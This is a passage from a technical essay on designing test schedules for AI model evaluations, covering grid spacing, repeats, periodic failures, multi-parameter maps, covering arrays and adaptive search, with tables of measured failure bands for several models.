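Along a line this takes little work. If *w*/*d* is a whole number *k* plus a fraction *f*, the region contains *k* + 1 test points with probability *f*, and *k* points otherwise. Writing *q* for (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that all the tests at one point succeed, the overall chance of a miss is

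(1 − *f*) *q*^*k* + *f* *q*^(*k*+1).

For a region narrower than the spacing, *k* is zero and this becomes 1 − (*w*/*d*)(1 − *q*), which can't fall below 1 − *w*/*d* however many repeats the evaluator adds.

These formulas depend on the random start in step 7. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *selecting sampling design* also includes a random start in its description of grid sampling. Sego and Wilson assume that a hotspot is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. Along a line, a random start makes that assumption unnecessary, because the chance of hitting the region is then the same wherever the region lies. If the grid always starts at a round number, *w*/*d* relies on a guess about where regions tend to fall.

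The second formula also assumes that the tests inside a region are independent, which is far from true for some tasks. Dai and Fan's rescans support the assumption for repeated counting. At lengths covered by all five scans, the five results agreed about as often as independent draws with the same average success rate would have. This held even for the one model that could be run at a temperature of zero.

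### More test points or more repeats

Suppose the evaluator can run only 200 tests across the range of 1,000, and can use them for many test points or for many repeats at fewer points. The table gives the chance of missing a region of width 20 or 10 where the model fails half the time.

| Spacing | Test points | Tests at each | Miss, width 20 | Miss, width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 6% | 25% |
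| 10 | 100 | 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 20 | 50 | 4 | 6% | 53% |
| 40 | 25 | 8 | 50% | 75% |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 60% | 80% |

For the wider region, the first three plans are equally good. Each puts exactly four tests inside the region, as four points tested once, two points tested twice or one point tested four times, so each has about a 6% chance (0.5 to the fourth power) of missing the failure. At a spacing of 50, ten tests at a point inside the region would almost certainly reveal the failure, but the grid has only a 40% chance of placing a point there.

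So repeats don't reduce the chance of detection until the spacing exceeds the width of the region. This is exactly true only when the width is a whole multiple of the spacing. With three tests every 15 lengths, the region usually gets three tests and sometimes six, and the chance of a miss rises to 9%. Uneven coverage always raises the average chance of a miss, because adding tests to a region lowers that chance by less than removing the same number raises it. Scattering all 200 tests at random would still put four in the region on average, but would miss it 13% of the time.

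Many points with few repeats are still the safer choice, because *w* is usually a guess. If the region turns out to be 10 lengths wide rather than 20, the plan with four repeats misses it about half the time, while the plan with single tests every 5 lengths misses it a quarter of the time (last column).

Repeated samples on the same item often give the same result, so they can miss a region of failure more often than its failure rate suggests. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. A failure rate of 0.5 in a region could likewise mean that half the items there always fail and the other half always succeed. Four repeats of one item every 20 lengths would then miss the region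 half the time, instead of the 6% expected if the repeats were independent. Using a new item for each repeat avoids this.

Zhou and colleagues were concerned with the precision of an average score, but they also favour new problems over repeats. The variance of the score over *N* problems with *n* runs each is

(*B* + *W*/*n*)/*N*,

where *B* is the variance in success rate between problems and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same problem. Repeats reduce only the second term. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by just 14%. If runs are the only cost, one run per problem gives the most precise score. If each problem costs *c* times as much to prepare as one run, the best number of runs is √(*cW*/*B*). With the ratio of *W* to *B* that they measured, repeats start to pay once a new problem costs about 3.5 runs.

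*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in the estimated score. The resulting plan allocates the budget to new questions until all 200 have been used, and then to new wordings of the prompt.

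When a program writes the items, such as sums or strings of letters, testing a new length takes no more work than repeating an old one. The case for repeats is stronger when someone has to write or check a long document for each length. Zhou and colleagues give a good reason to run each problem two or three times in either case, which is that noise between runs can't be separated from real differences between problems if each problem is run only once.

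### Why a surprising result needs repeats

Testing each point only once also picks up chance failures. If the model succeeds 98% of the time outside the region, the 200-test plan will produce about four failures there by chance and, on average, two inside the region. The evaluator cannot tell from single results which of these roughly six failures come from the region.

The remedy is to run new items at each length that failed. Suppose the evaluator runs ten more tests at each of the six and counts a length as part of a region only if at least three of the ten fail. A normal length meets that threshold less than once in a thousand times, while a length inside the region meets it about 95% of the time. The chance of finding and confirming the region is 92%, compared with 94% for seeing at least one failure in it. This takes about 60 extra tests, compared with 2,000 for running ten more at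 every test point.

Two failures at neighbouring test points are stronger evidence of a failure region than one failure. If each point had an independent 2% chance of failing, a scan of 200 points would contain such a pair only about 8% of the time. Close spacing with single tests therefore has another small advantage, because a region that contains four points can show up as a cluster of failures.

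Repeats are needed even at temperature zero. When Dai and Fan sent the same counting question eight times at temperature zero to a service that resold access to models, they got two different answers. An evaluator who records only one answer at each length could mistake either of them for the answer the model always gives.

### Even spacing and ratio spacing

Everything so far assumes a fixed distance between test points. The alternative is to multiply by a fixed ratio *r*, as in 100, 110, 121 and so on. This suits a region whose width grows in proportion to its position. If the upper end of a band is *b* times the lower end, a grid with ratio *r* and a random start places a point in the band with probability

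min(1, ln *b* / ln *r*).

The random start has to be uniform on a logarithmic scale, so the first point is the lowest length multiplied by *r* to the power of a random number between 0 and 1.

Even spacing and ratio spacing can require very different numbers of test points. Suppose the search covers lengths from 10 to 1,000, and the target is a failure band whose upper end is 1.10 times its lower end. If each test length is 1.10 times the previous one, about 50 points are enough to place one in any such band. Even spacing would require testing all 991 lengths, because a band that starts at length 10 is only one length wide. But if the band is 50 lengths wide and could be anywhere, even spacing requires about 20 points. Ratio spacing requires nearly 90, because its steps must shrink to 5% of the length to keep the gaps near 1,000 down to 50.

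The choice therefore depends on whether wide regions are expected at greater lengths. There is some sign of this in the nine counting bands that Dai and Fan measured. The four that begin below length 100 have a median width of 13.5, and the three that begin above 300 have a median width of 32. The relation is loose, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol's band begins at 93 and is 41 lengths wide. There is no comparable evidence for isolated regions, and there is no reason to expect a failure caused by one particular value to get wider as the numbers get larger.

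Ratio spacing is a sensible default for a first look, when the boundary could be at 20 or at 2,000. A search for isolated regions also needs another grid, because ratio spacing leaves wide gaps near the top of the range. For example, a grid that doubles from 1 to 512 leaves 255 untested lengths between its last two points.

### Three grids and nine measured bands

The table lists the test points from ordinary grids that fall inside each of the nine bands, to show what those grids would have found. The grid of powers of two has 10 points up to 512, the grid with steps of 100 has 10 points up to 1,000, and the grid with steps of 50 has 20.

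| Model | Band | Powers of two | Steps of 100 | Steps of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86 to 104 | none | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 to 134 | 128 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 98 to 107 | none | 100 | 100 |
| o3 | 98 to 107 | none | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 to 159 | none | none | 150 |
| GPT-5.4 | 205 to 216 | none | none | none |
| Claude Fable 5 | 313 to 345 | none | none | none |
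| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 347 to 391 | none | none | 350 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 396 to 426 | none | 400 | 400 |
| Bands with a point inside | | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number the formula predicts | | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

The prediction for steps of 50 is the sum of the nine widths, 220, divided by 50. Both round-number grids do much better than predicted because four of the bands happen to include length 100. That single test point accounts for most of the hits on the coarser grid and more than half of those on the finer one.

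The grid of 50s hit seven bands by luck. Moving it up by 25, to 25, 75, 125 and so on, reduces the number to four. Across all 50 possible starting points, the number varies from three to seven, so the round-number grid ties for the best. An evaluator who judged the method by those seven hits would think that steps of 50 usually find such bands, when on average they find about half. If the starting point is chosen at random, the formula correctly gives the plan's chance of hitting a band, although no single grid becomes better.

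Even when a grid point falls inside a band, a single test there cannot reveal partial success, because the evaluator has to see both a success and a failure. With *n* tests at a point where the success probability is *s*, the chance of seeing both is 1 − *s*^*n* − (1 − *s*)^*n*. With five tests, this chance is 94% when *s* is 0.5, but only 67% when it is 0.8 or 0.2. Single tests at closely spaced points can also show a mixture of successes and failures, provided that several of the points fall inside the band.

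### A schedule of 210 test points

Dai and Fan used a schedule that combines the two kinds of spacing. They tested every length up to 60, then every second length up to 200, every fifth up to 400 and every tenth up to 800, once each. A full scan to 800 would take almost four times as many tests. The last two columns give the narrowest region that each part of the schedule would have a 95% chance of finding, if the model failed there 95% of the time or half the time.

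| Lengths | Step | Test points | Width found, 95% failure | Width found, 50% failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60 | 1 | 60 | 1 | 5 |
| 62 to 200 | 2 | 70 | 2 | 10 |
| 205 to 400 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 25 |
| 410 to 800 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

From about length 30 onward, each step is at most about 3% of the length. The relative step is largest from 60 to 62, then shrinks to 1% at 200, jumps to 2.5% and shrinks again. Below 30 the relative steps are larger, but they can't be any smaller because lengths are whole numbers. The schedule is thus a rough form of ratio spacing that is easy to write down.

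It would have worked well for the nine measured bands. GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's bands would each contain three of its test points, GPT-5.6 Sol's would contain 21, and the others would contain between 5 and 13. These are enough points to locate every boundary and, in most cases, to show some mixture of right and wrong answers.

The schedule was meant to check which model a service really provides. Dai and Fan ran it on the reseller's service, which advertised models from several companies. Eight Claude names all gave boundaries between 460 and 480, although the real models with those names have boundaries from 92 to 622. Across the eight names, the answers were identical at 197 to 205 of the 210 lengths. The operator later confirmed that one model served all eight names. This check needs only a boundary and a reproducible set of wrong answers, so coarse steps at long lengths do little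 harm.

The schedule is less suitable for finding isolated regions of failure. Near length 700, a model could fail at nine lengths in a row without failing at any test point. In two of the schedule's four parts, from 62 to 200 and from 410 to 800, every test point is even, so a model could fail at every odd length in those ranges and still pass every test.

### Grids that coincide with a repeating failure

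Statisticians have long warned about this weakness of regular grids. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) gives the example of weather data collected once a year, which could all come from midsummer or all from midwinter. *Sampling Designs on Finite Populations with Spreading Control Parameters* (2017) explains that two values can appear in the same regular sample only if they leave the same remainder when divided by the step. With a step of 10, for example, no grid can include both lengths 240 and 251, and any grid with an even step contains only even lengths or only odd ones.

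More generally, suppose a failure recurs every *P* lengths and the grid has step *d*. The grid covers *P*/*g* of the *P* positions in the cycle, where *g* is the largest number that divides both *P* and *d*. A step of 10 covers one of the two positions in a cycle of 2, but all three in a cycle of 3. A step of 5 covers every position in both cycles.

Ait Hou and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 32B on lists of common words, and its scores give a real example. The table shows every grid with a step of 3 or 4 within their results for lengths 3 to 15.

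| Step | Lengths tested | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.05, 0.00 |
| 4 | 4, 8, 12 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.75 |
| 4 | 5, 9, 13 | 0.90, 0.65, 0.25 |
| 4 | 6, 10, 14 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.85 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.65, 0.75, 0.00 |
| 3 | 4, 7, 10, 13 | 1.00, 0.80, 1.00, 0.25 |
| 3 | 5, 8, 11, 14 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.05, 0.85 |

Each grid with a step of 4 gives a smooth curve that never rises. Two of the curves suggest that the model handles lists of 12 or 14 words well, and the other two suggest that it starts to fail at around 10. None of these curves alone would make an evaluator suspicious. The grids with a step of 3 use about as many test points, but the success rate in each falls and then rises again. In the last grid, it rises from 0.05 to 0.85, far more than chance would explain with 20 lists at each length.

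Accuracy can also rise and fall in cycles of 3. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of equal length, with 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. The likely cause is how the input is divided into tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, plus a shorter group for any left over, and it makes more mistakes when there is a shorter group. Often it lines the two numbers up wrongly, as if one had been shifted by a few places.

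Bie and colleagues checked for a cycle in the rate of these alignment errors across lengths. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into components that repeat at different intervals. A strong component with a period of three appeared in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which seem to group digits in threes. It was absent in the models that seem to receive digits one at a time.

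Even a ratio grid can miss this cycle. Doubling from 1 gives lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 digits. None of these is a multiple of three, so the grid would test GPT-5 only at lengths where it does worse. Doubling from 3 gives 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96, and would test it only at lengths where it does better. An evaluator who knows how a model divides its input can predict some cycles and choose a grid that includes every position in them.

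When the cycle is unknown, there are several remedies. They differ in how much protection they give.

A random start is the weakest option. If the step is 10 and the model fails at odd lengths, the grid is equally likely to contain only odd lengths or only even ones. The success rate averaged over many evaluations would be correct, but an evaluator who runs the test once will see a model that looks much better or much worse than it is.

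Choosing a step that shares few factors with likely cycles has no drawback. Steps of 7, 11 or 13 visit every position in any cycle that repeats every 2 to 6 lengths. The grid still needs enough points to show the pattern, and it would not reveal a cycle whose period equals the step.

Jittering means moving each test point by a separate random amount, for example by dividing the range into blocks and testing one random length in each. *Quasi-Systematic Sampling From a Continuous Population* (2016) develops designs that lie between a regular grid and fully random points, with an adjustable degree of regularity. Deliberate jitter is sometimes unnecessary. *ALEA* (2015), a tool that measures which parts of a computer program use the most energy, checks the processor at regular intervals, so in theory it could keep sampling the same piece of code if that piece ran once per interval. In practice,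 slight irregularities in the timer provide enough jitter.

Jittered points are less evenly spread, which makes narrow regions easier to miss. With one random point in each block of 20 lengths, a region 20 lengths wide contains no test point about one time in six, whereas a regular grid with the same spacing always has a point in it. Jitter makes a negligible difference when several points fall inside the region. In the earlier example of 200 single tests, jittering within blocks of 5 raises the chance of a miss only from 6.25% to 6.75%. If the spacing is close to the region's width, a small jitter is better. Moving each point up by 0 or 1 at random is enough to mix odd and even lengths, and it widens any gap by at most one.

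Testing neighbouring pairs, such as 100 and 101, then 120 and 121, is the most direct way to check for failures at every second length. The two lengths in a pair are almost equally hard, so a consistent difference between them suggests a cycle rather than a gradual decline. The evaluator can pool the results for even lengths and for odd lengths, so one test at each length is enough to detect a strong effect. A weak effect requires far more tests. In Qwen 2.5 72B, 300 prompts each for even and odd lengths were only just enough to detect it.

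Testing in pairs need not increase the number of tests. A pair every 10 lengths puts exactly four tests into any region 20 lengths wide, as do single tests every 5 lengths. For longer cycles, the evaluator can replace some pairs with runs of consecutive lengths. A run of 12 includes every position in any cycle of up to 12 lengths, and a second run elsewhere in the range shows whether the pattern recurs.

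The invented model from the beginning, which reverses lists of words, gets most odd lengths between 401 and 599 wrong. A grid with a step of 10 used 100 tests and missed this. If the 100 tests are instead arranged in pairs, at lengths 20 and 21, 40 and 41, and so on, they include ten odd lengths in that range. The model gets about seven of these wrong and nearly all the even lengths beside them right. The pair at 240 and 241 is in the hole at 233 to 256, and three pairs are on the slope in the 600s.

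## Test points for maps with two or more parameters

Many failures depend on two things at once. For example, whether a model finds a fact in a long text may depend on how much text comes before the fact and how much comes after it. An evaluator who varies only one of these, or raises both together, tests a single line across a two-dimensional map. The sums described earlier from Hiss and colleagues, which ran from three three-digit terms to ten ten-digit terms, lie on one diagonal, so those results can't separate the effect of more terms from that of more digits.

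### How the cost grows

Putting a test point in every tenth of a range takes 10 points for one parameter. Covering every combination of tenths takes 100 points for two parameters, 1,000 for three and a million for six, before any repeats. Halving the spacing doubles the number of points for one parameter, but multiplies it by 4 for two and by 64 for six.

Suppose that in the fact-finding test, the text before the fact and the text after it can each be 0 to 99,000 tokens long. If each length varies in steps of 1,000 tokens, the map has 10,000 settings. A grid with points every 10,000 tokens along each axis includes 100 of them.

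Adding parameters also makes a grid more likely to miss a region of failure, even when the spacing stays the same. With one parameter, a region as wide as the spacing always contains a test point. With two, the grid misses a round region of that width about one time in five. With six, the million-point grid misses a ball of that width 92% of the time, because the ball fills only 8% of the box that just encloses it.

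### A round patch on a square grid

Davidson (1994), in *ELIPGRID-PC*, traces the two-parameter calculation to Singer and Wickman's 1969 procedure for finding oval geological deposits. Singer published a punch-card program for it in 1972, and Gilbert's 1987 textbook applied the calculation to contaminated ground.

Take a square grid with spacing *d* and a random start, and a circular patch of radius *r*. The patch contains a test point whenever its centre lies within *r* of that point. Draw a circle of radius *r* around every test point. As long as *r* is at most *d*/2, the circles don't overlap, and they cover this share of the map, which is also the chance of a hit:

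π*r*²/*d*².

For a larger patch the circles overlap, and the overlap has to come off. Up to *r* = *d*/√2, the chance is

[π*r*² − 4*r*² arccos(*d*/2*r*) + *d*√(4*r*² − *d*²)] / *d*²,

and beyond that a hit is certain.

| Patch diameter ÷ spacing | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 1.2 | 95% |
| 1.41 or more | 100% |

In the fact-finding test, a 95% chance of hitting a round patch 12 thousand tokens across therefore requires test points 10 thousand tokens apart, or 100 points in total. For a patch half as wide, the same chance requires 400 points.

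As with one parameter, a test point that lands in a failing patch may not reveal it, so for small patches the evaluator has to multiply these figures by the chance that at least one repeat fails. PNNL's *Detecting Hot Spots*, a guide to a sampling program from a US national laboratory, recommends sampling the most likely places first and laying out a grid only if they turn up nothing. This is good advice for evaluators too, because they often have some idea of where a model will do badly.

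Whether a patch is round depends on the units of the parameters. If the evaluator expects patches to be twice as long in one parameter as in the other, the same formula applies once the grid is stretched to match. The shape of the grid matters less. According to *Standard Practice for Detecting Hot Spots Using Point-Net (Grid) Search Patterns*, a grid of equilateral triangles is at most 6% more likely to hit a circular patch than a square grid with the same number of points.

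### Long, thin patches

If an oval patch is no longer than the grid spacing, the chance of a hit is still its area divided by the area of one grid cell. A longer patch can cover two test points at once, so the chance also depends on its direction. The table gives results from Davidson's program for three ovals on a square grid.

| Length × width, in spacings | Area, in grid cells | Angle to the grid | Missed |
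|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 × 0.83 | 1.09 | 0° | 22% |
| 1.67 × 0.83 | 1.09 | 38° | 3% |
| 2.50 × 0.75 | 1.47 | 6° | 23% |
| 2.50 × 0.75 | 1.47 | random | 7% |
| 3.25 × 0.49 | 1.24 | 11° | 25% |
| 3.25 × 0.49 | 1.24 | random | 18% |

All three are larger than a grid cell, yet the grid can miss them about a quarter of the time. The first oval covers 1.09 test points on average at any angle. It covers two or more in 31% of positions when it lies along the grid, but in only 12% at 38°. Because the average is the same at both angles, the oval covers no test points in more positions when it lies along the grid.

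This is a problem for behaviour maps, because the evaluator chose the parameters on the axes for their likely effect on the model. A failure that depends mainly on one of them forms a region parallel to an axis, which is close to the worst direction for a square grid.

An evaluator who knows the direction in advance can align the grid with it. The engineering standard gives the example of an oval 200 feet long and 100 feet wide. For a 90% chance of a hit, the best grid has diamond-shaped cells about 348 feet long and 100 feet wide, with the long diagonal parallel to the oval. The oval's area is 90% of the cell's, so the oval almost never covers two points and almost no sampling is wasted.

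For irregular shapes, simulation is easier than geometry. The evaluator places thousands of imaginary regions on the map at random and counts how many contain a test point. In *Monte Carlo Tests of the ELIPGRID-PC Algorithm*, Davidson (1995) checked the program this way after finding a coding error in the 1972 original. The corrected program agreed with the simulation to within half a percentage point in 319 of 320 cases. The exception was a very thin oval on a rectangular grid, where they differed by about one percentage point. No case needed more than 91,000 imaginary regions, which a computer can now place in moments.

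### Other ways to place a hundred points

Testers of ordinary software also classify failures by shape. Chen, Leung and Mak credit Chan and colleagues with three patterns, called block, strip and point. In the fact-finding test, a model with a block pattern might fail when 40 to 49 thousand tokens come before the fact and 60 to 69 thousand come after it. With a strip pattern, it could fail whenever 30 to 32 thousand tokens follow the fact, however many come before. The strip could also run diagonally, if the model fails whenever the whole text is 100 to 102 thousand tokens long. In the point pattern, individual failing settings are scattered over the map.

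There are several alternatives to a square grid:

- Random points give a guarantee that doesn't depend on shape. If a region fills a share *v* of the map, *N* points miss it with probability (1 − *v*)^*N*. A hundred points have a 95% chance of hitting any region that fills 3% of the map, with any number of parameters.
- One random point in each of 100 equal blocks prevents large gaps.
- A Latin hypercube cuts each parameter's range into as many slices as there are points, and puts exactly one point in each slice of every parameter. A hundred points then test 100 different amounts of text before the fact and 100 after it, where a square grid tests 10 of each.
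- A low-discrepancy design keeps the share of points in any rectangular part of the map close to that part's share of the area. For two parameters, an evaluator can make one by hand, by writing the first value with two digits and reversing them to get the second, so that 37 thousand tokens before the fact go with 73 thousand after it. Computer-generated sequences, such as Sobol's, extend the idea to more parameters and allow the evaluator to add points later.

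The table compares these designs on the fact-finding map. Each design has 100 test points, and the model always fails inside the region. Each figure is an average over regions of the same shape in slightly different positions. The diagonal strip is near the middle of the map.

| Design | Block, 10 by 10 | Straight strip, 3 wide | Diagonal strip, 3 neighbouring totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 100% | 30% | 30% |
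| Random points | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| One random point per block | 75% | 97% | 96% |
| Latin hypercube | 67% | 100% | 95% |
| Reversed digits | 100% | 100% | 27% |

The square grid is excellent at finding blocks of failures but poor at finding strips. Reversing the digits still works well for blocks and also finds straight strips, but it can miss a narrow range of total lengths because the two values always add up to a multiple of 11. For scattered single failures, only the number of different settings tested matters, so designs that test the same number do equally well.

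One random point per block does better than purely random points in every column. This fits a result in *Proportional Sampling Strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), which considers dividing the inputs into parts and testing each part separately. Under certain conditions, the only such scheme that outperforms random testing wherever the failures lie is to make the number of tests in each part proportional to its size. An evaluator who doesn't know what shape of failure region to expect could reasonably start with one random point per block.

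If the evaluator has a good guess about the cause, it is better to change the parameters. For example, if total length might matter, the two axes can be total length and the fact's relative position. The diagonal strip then becomes parallel to an axis, and a Latin hypercube is sure to hit it. Some other failure will now run at an angle to the axes, such as one that depends on how much text follows the fact.

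An evaluator can also choose points that make the largest empty circle on the map as small as possible, so that any larger round region must contain a test point. The triangular grid does this best for two parameters, away from the edges of the map. Its largest empty circle here has a radius of 6.2 thousand tokens, compared with 7.1 thousand for the square grid. These designs are suited to finding blocks of failure, but give little guarantee of finding narrow strips.

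### When only some of the parameters matter

Six parameters need a million tests only if a failure requires particular values of all six. If it depends on two, the other four can take any value, and the failing region covers a hundredth of the map rather than a millionth.

A covering array uses this. It is a list of tests that includes, for any *t* parameters, every combination of their values at least once. The table assumes six parameters with ten values each, and a failure that occurs in one tenth of the range of each parameter that affects it.

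| Parameters that matter | Share of the map that fails | Random tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Tests in a covering array, for a certain hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 | 10 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 | 100 to 121 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 to 1,331 |
| 6 | 0.0001% | about 3 million | 1 million |

The lower figure in the last column is the least that could work, since two ten-valued parameters have 100 pairs of values. The higher figure comes from a standard construction for 11 values, with one value left out.

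The guarantee covers only the chosen values, not those between them, and an array built for pairs may miss a failure that needs three particular values together. Some combinations occur only once, so if a model fails half the time under such a combination, the test will miss the failure half the time. It also matters how the evaluator divides the input into parameters, as a recent study of image questions illustrates.

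### Combined changes to images and questions

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested every combination of two kinds of disturbance, so their results show what smaller test plans would have missed. They gave four open-weight models 1,500 questions about pictures. They altered the pictures in five ways, such as blur and noise, and the wording in five ways, such as typing errors and odd capital letters, each at four strengths. Each question therefore had 20 altered pictures, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two. The study collected about 2.6 million answers in all.

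The table shows how each model did in the joint tests, counting only the questions that it answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 tests with a single alteration.

| Model | Questions kept | Joint tests failed | Questions with at least one joint failure | Accepted after the 25 strongest pairs, but failing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.51% | 28.7% | 14.1% |
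| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.42% | 25.8% | 11.4% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 0.30% | 21.3% | 8.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.05% | 61.4% | 42.3% |

In three of the models, fewer than 1% of joint tests failed, but between 20% and nearly 30% of questions failed at least one. Both can be true because each question had 400 joint tests. Qwen2.5-VL's failures were concentrated in certain questions, which failed about seven of their 400 tests on average. If the failures had fallen on questions at random, about 87% of questions would have had at least one. For a question with seven failures, an evaluator choosing tests at random would need about 140 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

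Testing only the strongest alterations can miss failures at milder ones, even though a model that copes with heavy blur might be expected to cope with light blur. Wan and Wang's last test of only the strongest alterations pairs each picture alteration with each wording alteration, which takes 25 tests. For the two Qwen models, it missed almost two fifths of the affected questions. Qwen2.5-VL passed all 25 tests on one question but changed its answer from black to brown when the mildest blur was combined with a fairly mild spelling change. Testing all 100 pairs in which both alterations have the same strength, the diagonal of each small map, still left failures in 8.1% and 7.1% of the questions that passed.

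Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a stronger typing error can change different letters instead of adding mistakes to the weaker one, and a picture can get brighter at one strength and darker at the next. A failure at strength 3 and a success at strength 4 may therefore reflect one unlucky misspelling, and do not establish that these models have a band of failure at intermediate strengths. Separating the two explanations would require several different misspellings at each strength.

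Most of the failures are real. When Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of matched successes became failures. They also reviewed 71 failures that each decided a question's status on its own, and found 57 valid after settling disputes over synonyms and format.

Wan and Wang also tested covering arrays. If the altered picture is one parameter and the altered wording is another, covering every pair of values takes all 400 tests. They instead treated the kind and strength of each alteration as separate parameters, four in all, so that 25 tests cover every pair of values. The next table gives the share of affected questions that each plan found with 25 joint tests, excluding inputs that an alteration left unchanged.

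| Order of testing | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array, average of 64 | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest first | 65% | 68% |
| Most frequent failures of the other three models first | 80% | 80% |

Testing the strongest alterations first worked better than even the best of the 64 arrays, although strength only partly predicted failure. The failures often depended on all four parameters at once, and an array designed to cover pairs isn't guaranteed to find those.

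Records from other models were an even better guide, including for pictures that were not used to set the order. Collecting these records from scratch takes more than 300,000 calls to the other models, but an evaluator who has already mapped several models can reuse them. All four models are small, with 2.7 to 8 billion trained weights, so the failure rates may not hold for today's leading models.

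### Inputs without numerical parameters

An evaluator can measure how far one prompt is from another, even though wording has no natural axis. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) generate many variants of a programming task's description. They sort the variants by distance from the original and test them in that order until the model's program differs too much from the one it wrote for the original. They then report the distance of the last success and the distance of the first failure, which can differ because there may be no variant in between.

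This reduces a map with very many dimensions to a single parameter, but the result depends on the measure of distance. As with the first error in a counting scan, adding variants can reduce the distance to the first failure but never increase it. Since testing stops at the first failure, the evaluator doesn't learn whether that variant is an isolated failure or the edge of a large region.

Another way to spread tests out is adaptive random testing, which repeatedly picks, from a set of random candidates, the input farthest from those already tested. Liu and Chen reason that if one test finds no failure, tests far from it may be more likely to find one than tests near it. In *Failure-Based Testing*, a 2026 conference talk, Chen notes that the method uses only one property of failures, that they lie next to each other.

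For prompts, that property is far from certain. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) tried a version of the method on 46 prompt templates, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each order of testing was scored on how early it found the failures, with random order getting about 50. The best measure of distance, which compares how well texts compress together, improved the score by 7% on average. It scored 83 on a task about following directions, where random order scored 48, but only 36 on a logic puzzle with three objects, where random order scored 50. On the puzzle, spreading the tests out delayed the discovery of failures. An evaluator who relies on distance between prompts should therefore still choose some prompts at random.

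## Adaptive sampling and what it can miss

Adaptive random testing uses the locations of earlier tests, but not whether the model passed them. Most other adaptive methods use the results as well, and they can locate a boundary with far fewer tests than a grid needs. They need fewer tests because they assume something about the shape of the map, and they may miss a region that breaks this assumption however many tests the evaluator runs.

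### Bisection and staircases

Bisection makes the strongest assumption, that a model which fails at one value of the parameter also fails at every higher value. The evaluator tests the middle of the range, continues in the upper half after a success or the lower half after a failure, and keeps halving. For list lengths from 1 to 1,000, ten tests are enough to find the longest list the model can handle, because ten tests can distinguish 1,024 possibilities and there are only 1,001, including zero.

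That count assumes noiseless tests. If the boundary is sharp but 2% of results on either side of it indicate the wrong side, all ten results will be correct only 82% of the time, and a single wrong result sends the search permanently into the wrong half. Taking the majority of three tests at each step raises the chance that all ten steps are correct to 99%, but requires 30 tests.

Inside a transition band, results are close to coin tosses and repeating a test helps much less. The theory is also weaker there. According to *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, earlier work had proved that adaptive sampling can beat a fixed plan when noise is bounded, meaning that the odds at every point stay at least a fixed distance from 50/50. That work had not settled the unbounded case, which may be more common in practice.

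A staircase handles noise better because it never rules out part of the range. The evaluator raises the length by one step after each success and lowers it by one step after each failure, so the tests cluster around the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If the evaluator raises the length only after two successes in a row, the tests cluster instead where the model succeeds about 71% of the time, because the probability of two successes in a row is then one half.

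Both methods can miss isolated regions of failure. The invented model that reverses lists fails at lengths 233 to 256 and gets most odd lengths between 401 and 599 wrong, and its accuracy falls permanently in the 600s. If the evaluator rounds each midpoint down, bisection starts at 500, 750 and 625, and most likely ends in the 600s, where accuracy is falling. If the evaluator rounds up, the first test is at 501, an odd length where the model fails 70% of the time. If it fails, the next test is at 251, inside the first failing region. The remaining eight tests are at 126, 189, 220, 236, 228, 232, 234 and 233, and bisection places the boundary between 232 and 233.

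That exact run of results would happen about half the time. Nothing in it looks wrong, because the model succeeded at all five tested lengths up to 232 and failed at all five above. The evaluator would report a limit of 232 for a model that handles most lists of length 600.

Qwen 2.5 32B's failures at odd lengths would mislead a search in the same way. If the majority of its 20 lists decides the result at each length, bisection puts the model's limit at 10, 12 or 14 words, depending on the starting range and the rounding. A staircase that moves one word at a time would mostly alternate between 10 and 11 words and rarely reach 12.

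### Testing where success is near one half

Item-response methods, which come from educational testing, replace the sudden step with a smooth curve. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each language model an ability θ and each test item a difficulty β, and sets the probability of success to

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

This is the logistic curve. It equals 0.5 when ability matches difficulty, 0.73 when ability is one unit (called a logit) higher, and 0.98 when it is four logits higher.

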